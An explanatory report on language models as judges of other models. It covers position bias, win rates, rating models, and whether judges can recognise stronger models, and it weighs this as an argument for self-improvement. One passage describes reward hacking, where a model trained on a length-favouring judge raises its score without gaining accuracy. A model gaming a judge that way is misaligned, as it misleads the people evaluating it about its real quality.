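# Whether Language Models Can Recognise and Prefer Stronger Models, and What That Implies About Self-Improvement

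## Language models as judges of other models' answers

A language model is a program that continues text, so it can answer a question by continuing from it. Since about 2023, developers and researchers have also used these models as judges, asking them to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as using large language models (LLMs) to evaluate things by set rules, criteria or preferences.

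Researchers use language models as judges mostly because human judges are expensive. A short script can check a sum against an answer key, but a travel essay has no answer key, and people take a long time to read thousands of essays. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model could replace human judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

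Language models now do much routine judging, including for leaderboards, the public tables that rank models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, for example, sets models tasks from 44 occupations and rates them from blind comparisons of two submissions at a time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges makes those comparisons; in a related test the panel consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the firm uses several judges to reduce bias towards work from a judge's own family of models. Developers also use judges' verdicts to filter data, keeping the better examples, and as rewards in training, where a favourable verdict makes similar answers more likely in future. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both evaluation and this use of rewards as established. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) warns that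 a judge's systematic biases are especially insidious when its verdicts supervise another model's training.

### Why one model gives many answers

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then draws one of them, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token.

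A single sampled token can decide a model's final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it happens to write that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. To see how common such forks are, they took answers from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with other probable tokens, and let the model finish from there. In one trivia question, the correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer up to the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in a wrong name.

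The same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times under identical conditions on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The model succeeded at least once on 47 tasks but all three times on only 14, so success on the other 33 depended on the run. A model can solve many more tasks when it gets more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an older coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each, where one success was enough.

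Results can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. *WatchPoint* (2026) had a model attempt 980 web-development tasks twice at temperature zero, and it passed once and failed once on 113 of them. Results were steadier in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which repeated a suite of particle-physics tasks five times with ten locally run models. There, 82.5% of the combinations of model and task gave the same result every time.

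Much of this noise averages out over many tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up software, the same system's result on the same task varied between runs by an average of 6.9 to 13.2 points, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. It is therefore easier to tell which of two models is better than which of two particular answers is better.

### From two answers to a verdict

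In a pairwise comparison, a judge is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues print a full example, in which GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, answer a question about business etiquette in Japan. The prompt instructs the judge to be impartial, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow these instructions. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that a script can extract the verdict.

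GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 wrote that it was more detailed and covered more topics, such as dress code and language. When the same two answers came in the opposite order, GPT-4 wrote that Vicuna's answer was more detailed and covered more topics.

This is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and here it persisted despite an explicit instruction to avoid it. Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each question, so that the two were close in quality, and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test is hard, since even people would struggle to separate some of those pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the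 bias is strongest when the difference in quality is small. Models released since 2023 still show it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three lightweight models on 1,120 pairs, and swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and to record a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie. Another method asks only once per pair, with the answers in random order, and relies on the bias averaging out over many pairs.

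A little algebra from Zhang and colleagues explains why two orders are needed. Let θ be how far the judge favours answer A for what it contains, and β its pull towards whichever answer comes first. Take the log-odds of a verdict for A, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the judge picks A divided by the probability that it picks B. In their model:

- with A first, the log-odds are 2θ + 2β
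- with B first, they are 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines cancels β and leaves 4θ. With only one order, the evaluator sees the sum of θ and β and cannot tell a good answer from a favoured position. The model assumes that position bias is the same for every question and that the judge has no other bias, which is optimistic. If a judge prefers long answers, for example, θ includes that preference, and swapping the order will not remove it.

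Evaluators then combine the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge chose a given model's answer. Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and one model wins 55, loses 25 and ties 20. Its win rate is 55% over all comparisons, or 69% if the evaluator drops the ties. Evaluators use both conventions. With more than two models, they can average each model's win rate against all the others.

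Researchers can also use a judge's pairwise choices to fit a rating for each model. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a rating *r*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1/(1 + e^(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)). Equal ratings give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on the same idea but update after each comparison. Any such scale puts the models in a single order, but a judge's choices may not fit one. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may choose A over B and B over C, and then not choose A over C.

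### What makes a model stronger

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. To find out whether the judge chose well, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is a way to check correctness that does not depend on the judge, such as the known answer to a sum or a test suite for code. In this report, one model is stronger than another if it does better on tasks with ground truth.

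"Stronger" has to be defined independently of the judge's own score. If it meant "chosen more often by the judge", then the claim that judges prefer stronger models would be true by definition, even for a judge that always picked the longer answer.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B, which was not trained for conversation, scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, while a version of the smaller Vicuna-7B trained on about 3,000 conversations scored 37.3%. GPT-4, marking the same two models' MT-Bench answers out of 10, gave LLaMA-13B 2.61 and Vicuna 5.95. These marks were reasonable, since an untuned model makes a poor conversational partner, but they would be misleading as a measure of what the models knew. The 85% agreement with people does not show whether GPT-4's judgements were correct, because it measures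 how closely they matched human opinion, which can also be wrong.

Strength also depends on the task. *Artificial Analysis* builds its main index from four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), and a model can lead in coding while it trails elsewhere. Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. *ISA-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning about computer instruction sets. In its HRM environment, Gemma-4 31B solved an average of 17.7 of 36 tasks at the first attempt, against 5.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. In another environment, MHRD, Qwen led by 4.7 to 2.3 out of 8 at the first attempt, but Gemma led by 7.7 to 5.3 when the models had up to five attempts per task. Eight tasks are not many, but the reversal shows that a definition of strength should include the number of attempts.

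A model is stronger than another only on a particular set of tasks and under particular rules, and the ranking can also change with the difficulty of the tasks. *VERAS* (2026) reports that on the planning tasks of *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed more of the easy tasks than V4 Pro (47% against 40%) but fewer of the hard ones (6% against 14%). Their overall results were almost level.

### Recognising, preferring and being right

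A judge that favours stronger models might be doing any of three things. It might recognise which of two models is more capable overall. It might prefer that model's answers, which here means only that it chooses them more often. Or it might be right about a particular answer, meaning that its choice matches the ground truth.

A judge can recognise and prefer the stronger model without checking any answers. Suppose model X gets 90 of 100 questions right and model Y gets 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both are right on 54 questions, both are wrong on 4, only X is right on 36, and only Y is right on 6. Now suppose a judge can identify X's answers by their style, has learned that X is more capable, and always chooses X. On the 42 questions where exactly one answer is correct, it picks the correct one 36 times, or 86%, which looks like skill at checking answers. But it is wrong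 on all 6 questions where only Y is right, and it would have no basis for choosing between two of X's own answers.

A judge may recognise the stronger model without preferring its answer. If the user wants one line and model X always writes a page, the judge could correctly name X as more capable and still choose model Y's answer.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise stronger models, using only tasks that the models had solved correctly so that judges could not tell them apart by correctness. Judges compared records of how the models reached their solutions, and the researchers used the verdicts to estimate each model's ability on harder tasks. Those estimates had less than a fifth of the error of estimates from the benchmark scores alone.

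In the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected, judges tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer even when both answers were right or both were wrong. Such pairs made up almost 60% of the total, close to the 58% in the invented example.

Judging a single answer correctly can be much harder. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can pick the correct answer from two. A judge built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 57%, while guessing would score about 50%. A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a maths problem about the price of some books, with two proposed totals, $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three parts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When asked the same question without the proposed answers, it gave the right total, $280.

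## The argument that preferring stronger models shows self-improvement is possible

A language model that prefers a stronger model's answers seems to contain information about what makes an answer good that it does not use when writing its own. If so, it might improve by writing several answers to each question and training on the ones it rates highest. Parts of this argument appear in research papers and forum posts, but no single work seems to set out all of it, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction.

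1. Without knowing who wrote them, a judge chooses a stronger model's answers over answers of its own level.
2. The choice tracks what makes the stronger model stronger, such as correct reasoning.
3. The judge therefore holds information about quality that its own answers do not express.
4. The model's own answers to a question vary in that quality, and the model can tell which are better.
5. Training the model towards the answers it prefers raises its performance by ground truth.

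The conclusion is that, on tasks where all five premises hold, a model can improve by training on its own verdicts, without a stronger model or ground truth. This is narrow self-improvement. Researchers need ground truth only afterwards, to confirm that the model improved.

The first three premises concern answers from two different models, while the last two concern a model and its own answers. A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model answers a certain problem correctly with probability *p*. It writes two answers, and when exactly one is correct it picks that one with probability *a*. Both answers are correct with probability *p*², and exactly one is correct with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The answer it keeps is therefore correct with probability

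*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1).

If *p* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.8, then 42.6% of the kept answers are correct, up from 30%. If training made the model as accurate as its kept answers, it would gain 12.6 points. The gain is zero if the model always gets the problem right or always gets it wrong, because the judge then never has a right and a wrong answer to choose between. It is also zero if the judge is guessing (*a* = 0.5), and a judge that usually prefers the wrong answer makes the model worse. The judge's accuracy on pairs from two different models does not appear in the formula.

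### Where the argument appears in print

The closest published statement of this argument is a comment by Quintin Pope on the LessWrong forum post *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope writes that a system learning on its own has to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. He describes a model M and a classifier C, which scores M's outputs. A developer samples from M until an output scores well, collects many such outputs, trains a new model on them and repeats. C can be a person, a program that runs the code M writes, or a version of M itself. Pope covers premises 4 and 5 but does not derive them from a preference for stronger models.

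In the LessWrong discussion *Planning in LLMs*, another commenter, faul_sname, similarly expects that a model could learn to recover from its own reasoning errors "as long as recognizing a good output is easier than generating a good output".

Evidence for the first two premises comes from work on ranking models, including the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that judges' verdicts predicted ability, but that predictions from a solution's length and simple features of its prose were not significantly better than predictions from benchmark scores alone. This suggests that the judges responded to more than length. Comparisons that include the judge's own answer are harder to interpret. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a model may favour its own answers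 out of bias or because they are better.

OpenAI researchers came close to stating premise 3 in a passage quoted in the forum post *OpenAI GPT based LLMs show ability to discriminate between...*. They found that models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at writing critiques of the flaws, and concluded that the models could detect some flaws that they could not or did not describe.

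Jiang, Zhang and colleagues state the step from premise 3 to premise 4 as a condition in *Self-[In]Correct* (2024). They write that a model can consistently improve its earlier answers only if it is better at discriminating among them than at producing a first answer. They hypothesise that models are not reliably better at discriminating.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) turns premises 4 and 5 into a general procedure in which a model verifies its own outputs, filters or reweights them accordingly, and trains on the result. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from the filtering or reweighting. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025) asserts premise 5 directly. It claims, from experiments with number puzzles and integrals, that a model's own verdicts can reward it reliably without known answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) motivate self-reward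 by arguing that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, which training on human preferences may not provide. They therefore have the model judge its own answers during training.

### Why recognising can be easier than producing

Premise 3 is less surprising because choosing a good answer often doesn't take the same skill as writing one. A mathematician looking for a proof has to choose each line from many possible ones, most of which don't help, while a reader checking the finished proof only has to ask whether each line follows from the earlier ones. If a proof has 20 lines and there were 10 plausible choices for each, someone searching blindly would have 10²⁰ possible proofs to consider, but a reader would make only 20 checks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check,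 and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. Roughly, the class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it. However, NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect that checking is easy for problems outside NP.

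Judging an answer can also be easier for a language model than writing one because one unlucky token can spoil a long answer, whereas a verdict can be a single token. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes this point about factual questions, where the verdict may be just True or False, and compares it to how a person who cannot recall a name may still pick it out of a list. The paper also notes that researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for at least three different phenomena, so a gap on factual questions does not establish one for reasoning.

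The comparison with proofs is weakest for open-ended writing. A proof can be checked line by line, but a story's quality depends on how its parts work together and on who is reading. Whatever makes someone a poor writer may also make them a poor judge. Even with code, a beginner can see that a program runs without noticing that the next programmer will struggle to change it. Pope thinks most important real-world fields lack a good check. In chess the rules determine who won, and in pure mathematics it is easy to build a reliable checker, but no quick test can show which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

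Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that stops, for example, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. One reply is that a checker can reject anything it cannot confirm and ask for something clearer, so it does not need to handle every case. This would work in training, where a model can discard its doubtful answers and still have plenty left. But the discarded answers are likely to include the most difficult and original ones, so the model would train mostly on what it already understands.

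*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that language models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. One test is whether a model that can answer a question can also select the right answer from a list. GPT-4's mistake over the price of the books fits this pattern, although both the example and the hypothesis date from 2023.

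A more recent experiment suggests that the two abilities are linked but not identical. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model tried to resolve faults, sometimes with a user's feedback and sometimes without. The same model then judged pairs of answers from a smaller model, one written with feedback and one without. It preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could resolve the fault unaided, and 72.2% on queries where it could not. The second figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model could often recognise a better answer where its own unaided attempts had failed, which supports premise 3. But because the answers came from a smaller model, the result does not settle premise 4.

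### Three imagined judges

Three imagined judges, all of which prefer the stronger model's answers, show how the argument can fail after premise 1.

The first judge rewards only length. Suppose the stronger model happens to write longer answers, and this judge picks them nearly every time. Premise 1 holds, but premise 2 fails, because length is not what makes the model stronger. If the weaker model trains on this judge's verdicts, its answers will get longer and its win rate will rise, but its accuracy may not change. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score a judge gives without improving what the score is meant to measure. A researcher could expose this judge by padding the weaker model's answers and checking whether the judge then prefers them.

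Length could be a useful clue in some cases, for example if longer answers contain more working and the working prevents mistakes. Even then, the clue might not carry over to premise 4. A stronger model's answers might be both longer and better on average than a weaker model's, but the longest of a single model's answers to a question might be the one in which its reasoning went wrong.

The second judge has an answer key. It prefers the stronger model because that model gets more answers right, so premises 1 and 2 hold. Premise 3 fails because the information about quality is in the key, not in the model. Training on this judge's verdicts could work very well, since the key also identifies the correct answers among the model's own samples. But this training relies on ground truth, so it is not narrow self-improvement. The same applies to Pope's procedure when his classifier C is a program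 that runs the model's code and scores the output.

The third judge recognises a good chess move only when someone explains it. Suppose the stronger model suggests a knight move and explains that the knight will attack both the king and the queen, so the opponent must lose the queen. The judge follows the explanation, confirms it on the board and prefers the move. Premises 1 and 2 hold. A limited form of premise 3 also holds, because the judge can use an explanation it could not have written.

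Premise 4 fails because the judge relied on an explanation that the stronger model supplied. When the weaker model suggests its own moves, the same knight move may be among them, but without the explanation the judge has no reason to choose it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike describes a similar effect in people, who find it much easier to confirm a bug in a program once somebody has pointed to it than to find it themselves. Developers could train the weaker model on the stronger one's explanations, but that would be distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers or verdicts). The argument would work if the weaker model sometimes wrote a correct explanation itself, because the judge could then reward it.

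None of these judges provides a separate test of premise 5, which can fail even when the other four hold. A judge may be reliable on a model's usual answers, but training may then push the model towards unusual answers that the judge overrates.

### What recursive self-improvement would need

A model could improve once by using its own verdicts and then stop improving. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger claim that each improved system makes the next improvement possible. This claim requires a sixth premise, that the judge also improves or can already rank answers that are better than those the model now gives.

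By the earlier formula, if the judge stayed 80% accurate on the model's mixed pairs, the model's success rate on the problem would rise from 30% to 43%, 57% and then 72% over three rounds, without any improvement in the judge. The judge's accuracy is unlikely to stay that high, because training removes the mistakes it can catch and leaves the ones it misses. As its accuracy on the remaining pairs falls towards 50%, the gains shrink towards zero. If the model never solves a problem, its success rate on that problem stays at zero.

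The forum writer harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, described this limit with the example of a model that trains on its own short stories. If the filter cannot distinguish a very good story from an excellent one, the model improves only until the filter rates all its stories equally. Another forum writer, gwern, replied that the source of new information matters more. A program learning Go can generate new information by playing, because the rules determine everything about the game. But a model cannot work out the gender of a French noun by thinking if its training gave it no hint. In gwern's view, training on one's own most common answers brings out an ability that was already there, and is "a trick that only works once", apart from some tidying up in later rounds. A commenter in *Planning in LLMs* reported that such gains stopped after two or three rounds. These are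 informal observations about earlier models, and they do not show that every method must stop so soon.

The more recent *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes similar limits. It used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got better at puzzles with two or three characters by learning from its own feedback. Without ground truth (known correct answers), its feedback was not good enough for it to reach puzzles with six to eight characters, so its self-improvement was narrow rather than recursive.

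A fixed test can also stop being useful for AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score best. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), progress slows or stalls once the agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. The same researchers, Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, write in *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) that the level at which these systems stop improving generally depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement. Judges can reach their limits surprisingly early. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), people checked questions on which two judges disagreed. One judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, and disagreements became more common as the problems got harder.

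The other way to satisfy the sixth premise is for the judge to improve along with the model. Yuan and colleagues report that their model got better at judging as it got better at following instructions, though they expect the effect to level off. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model that answers questions. During training, the judge's score on RM-Bench, a test for judges, rose by 3.70 points for chat, 1.24 for mathematics and 0.34 for code. It improved most on the hardest comparisons, which matter more as the answering model gets stronger and makes fewer obvious mistakes. But the gains in mathematics and code are small, and a judge would have to keep improving for the improvement to be recursive.

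*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also warns that if one family of models supplies the answers, the training targets and the verdicts, a rising score may mean only that the models agree with one another more. Researchers therefore need to test both the judge and the model independently.

Some sources do not distinguish the two kinds of self-improvement. One forum post, *[Linkpost] Self-Rewarding Language Models*, called the method of Yuan and colleagues "a significant step towards recursive self-improvement", although three rounds of training cannot show that later rounds would help. A survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, requires the process to run without continuous human supervision and each round to build on the last, but it allows teacher models and outside verifiers. A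 model that kept learning from a stronger teacher could therefore count as self-improving under this definition, even if its own verdicts contributed nothing.

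## Whether weaker models can pick out stronger ones

The first premise is easiest to test on whole models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) asked language models from one half-year to judge which of two models was more capable. Often, one of the two came from the following half-year.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. The researchers recreated this situation with past models. They treated the models from one half-year as references, whose capabilities they already knew, and tried to predict the capabilities of eight target models from the next half-year. The main results cover science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, with 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026 and seven or eight references for each period.

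In each domain, the researchers counted a task as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The judges saw work on up to 100 of these tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. They saw full transcripts, including the model's visible reasoning and tool use, but only where the model had reached the right answer. The judges never saw the remaining, harder tasks, which the researchers used only to measure how capable each model was.

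To measure capability, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In this version, a model of capability θ solves a task with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one quarter for a question with four options and zero for an open question. A model whose capability, θ, equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time if it is open and 62.5% of the time if it has four options. The researchers estimated *a* and *b* once, from all the models, and then estimated each model's θ from the harder tasks alone. Because the difficulties stayed fixed, models from different half-years are measured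 on the same scale.

### From verdicts to an estimate of capability

The judge in each test was one of the three strongest references. In its prompt, the judge received a task and two transcripts, was told that both solutions were correct and that one of the two models was more capable, and was asked which one. Each pair of transcripts came from either a target and a reference or two references, and the judge saw it in both orders.

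The researchers used the pairs of references to calibrate the judge, since they knew the capabilities of both models. They assumed that

log-odds of a win = *k* × (difference in capability),

where *k* is the judge's sensitivity. With *k* = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a lead of one point gives the stronger model about 73% of the verdicts. With the same lead, a *k* of 2 gives 88% and a *k* of 0.2 gives only 55%. The researchers estimated *k* separately for each benchmark, and excluded a benchmark if the estimate was zero or negative, meaning that the judge showed no tendency to pick the stronger reference.

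They then used the formula in reverse, to estimate a new model's capability from the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the new model over a reference of capability 0.5 in 70 of 100 verdicts. The researchers add one win and one loss to keep the log-odds finite, which gives log(71/31), or about 0.83. If *k* is 1, the new model's estimated capability is 0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33. If *k* is 2, the same 70 wins imply a smaller lead, and the estimate is 0.91. The final prediction is a weighted average over all the references and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the references' average capability.

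A judge can be wrong nearly half the time and still be useful under this method. If it picks the stronger model in 55% of 1,000 independent comparisons, its lead over guessing is about three times the standard deviation expected from chance. But averaging only reduces random mistakes. If the judge consistently overrates the weaker model's way of working, more comparisons will make the wrong answer look more certain.

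### How well the judges did

Across the 16 targets, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gives every target the average capability of the references. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about half a unit with the judges' verdicts and 1.2 units without them. For comparison, GLM-5.1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, two targets from early 2026, were about one unit apart in coding.

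The errors did not grow detectably in any of the four domains as targets got further ahead of the strongest reference, whereas the errors of the other methods the researchers tried did grow. This supports the first premise, because the judge was a reference and many targets were stronger than it. In coding in early 2026, for example, the judge was Kimi K2 Thinking, with an estimated capability of 1.07. Six of the eight targets had higher estimates, and two of them, GLM-5.2 at 1.70 and GLM-5.1 at 1.91, were clearly ahead. The squared error for that group was 0.11, against 1.64 for the baseline. Excluding verdicts in which a judge assessed its own work, where self-preference could have interfered, did not change the main results.

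The researchers also tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers usually hide these models' reasoning, so the researchers hid it for every model in this test. The judges' verdicts still beat the baseline on all six.

The judges needed to see two transcripts side by side. When they rated one transcript at a time from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01, and the improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant. One printed example, a question about the possible energies of a quantum system, shows why. Both gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GLM-5.2 answered correctly, and Kimi K2 Thinking rated each answer 6 out of 10. In direct comparisons, it named GLM-5.2 as more capable whichever answer came first, because GLM-5.2 derived a result that gpt-oss-20b had only recalled.

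However, GLM-5.2 made a slip in the derivation. It wrote that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1 instead of 2, and none of the judge's verdicts mentioned this. The judge was right about the model but seems to have rewarded it for including a derivation without checking the derivation closely, though this is only one example.

Removing parts of the transcripts gives some idea of what the judges relied on. Without the models' reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the records of tool use raised the error to 0.79 in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, although tool use made up about half of the transcripts in both domains.

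### Where the judges failed

The gains were statistically significant only in coding (an error of 0.14 against 2.14) and cybersecurity (0.26 against 1.39). Both domains involve long tasks with many steps, which two models can complete in very different ways. Average errors also fell in science (to 0.21) and mathematics (to 0.42), but less reliably. When the researchers repeated the test on five half-years in each of these two domains, going back to early 2024, the judges failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases.

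The worst failure came in mathematics in early 2025, when the targets first included reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The judges placed the five reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low, giving a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other three targets. Over all eight targets, using the verdicts was slightly worse than ignoring them, with an error of 3.97 against 3.41 for the baseline. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, but this drop could be due to chance, and the error was still large.

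The calibration assumes that a sign of capability in old models is also a sign of capability in new ones, which was not true here. An evaluator could not have seen this from the verdicts and would have discovered it only by testing the new models on harder tasks with known answers. This is a serious weakness in using old judges on new kinds of model, where an independent estimate would be most useful.

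Unfamiliarity seems to be a bigger problem for the judges than the strength of the models they assess. In science, the error for targets from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Error also grew with the time gap when newer references were used to assess older targets, and the direction made no clear difference.

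A stricter definition of saturation also weakened the results. In the main test, weaker models could fail some of the saturated tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and target had solved, the judges' error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It was only 19% in coding but 118% in science, where the verdicts no longer helped. This may be partly because the stricter rule removes the tasks on which strong and weak solutions look most different.

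### Recognising a model and preferring its answers

The judges in this study had to say which model was more capable, not which answer was better. The first premise is about preference, so this is only indirect evidence for it. The prompt also stated that both solutions were correct, which a judge used during training would not know.

The comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected provide separate evidence about preference. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on their answers to 750 user requests. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, ranked OpenAI's o3 first, although DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model and is much weaker than o3 at mathematics and coding.

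The 750 requests included creative writing, mathematics and software problems, and most had no answer key. The researchers therefore compared the judges' rankings with public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, though such votes are not ground truth.

### How opponents affect a ranking

The number of comparisons needed to test every pair of models grows quickly as models are added. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so 750 requests require 173,250 comparisons from each judge. Many evaluators therefore choose one model, called an anchor, and rank the others by how often they beat it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of the 22 models as the anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

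Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking, and 0.818 when it was o3. Ignoring ties, this means about 98% and 91% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. Agreement with the public's ranking was much lower. The best anchor reached a τ of 0.581 (about 79% of pairs), and o3 was again the worst at 0.324 (about 66%).

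The strongest and weakest models make poor anchors because most comparisons with them don't help rank the other models. If o3, as the anchor, beats both model A and model B on a request, the result doesn't show whether A or B is better. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. Weak anchors are also uninformative because nearly every model beats them.

Close contests therefore need more requests than the benchmark contains. Suppose two models get different results against the anchor on some requests, and one of them does better on 55% of those. An evaluator needs 617 such requests to detect the difference reliably. With o3-mini, the most informative anchor, the average pair of models got different results on only 61% of requests, so the evaluator needs 1,012 requests in total. With o3 as the anchor, the total is 1,372. An evaluator with 750 requests could easily miss a real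 difference and wrongly conclude that the judge had no preference for the stronger model.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compares each target with all the references, so it does not depend on one anchor. Strong references were the most useful, and removing them did more damage than removing weak ones. This is compatible with o3 being a poor anchor, because a strong reference is closely matched with a new model near the top of the scale, while the other references still provide comparisons further down.

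Ranking models against an anchor also requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, so that they fit a single order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges' preferences were not transitive. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 60% of comparisons, then with C as the anchor, B scores 60% and A scores 40%. B therefore ranks above A, even though the judge prefers A when it compares them directly. Using A or B as the anchor produces the same contradiction for the other two models.

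Comparing all three pairs would show the cycle, but it wouldn't produce a correct order. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three models the same rating. If the models do differ in strength, at least one of the judge's three preferences must favour the weaker model of a pair. A judge with many such cycles cannot reliably prefer stronger models, however many answers it compares.

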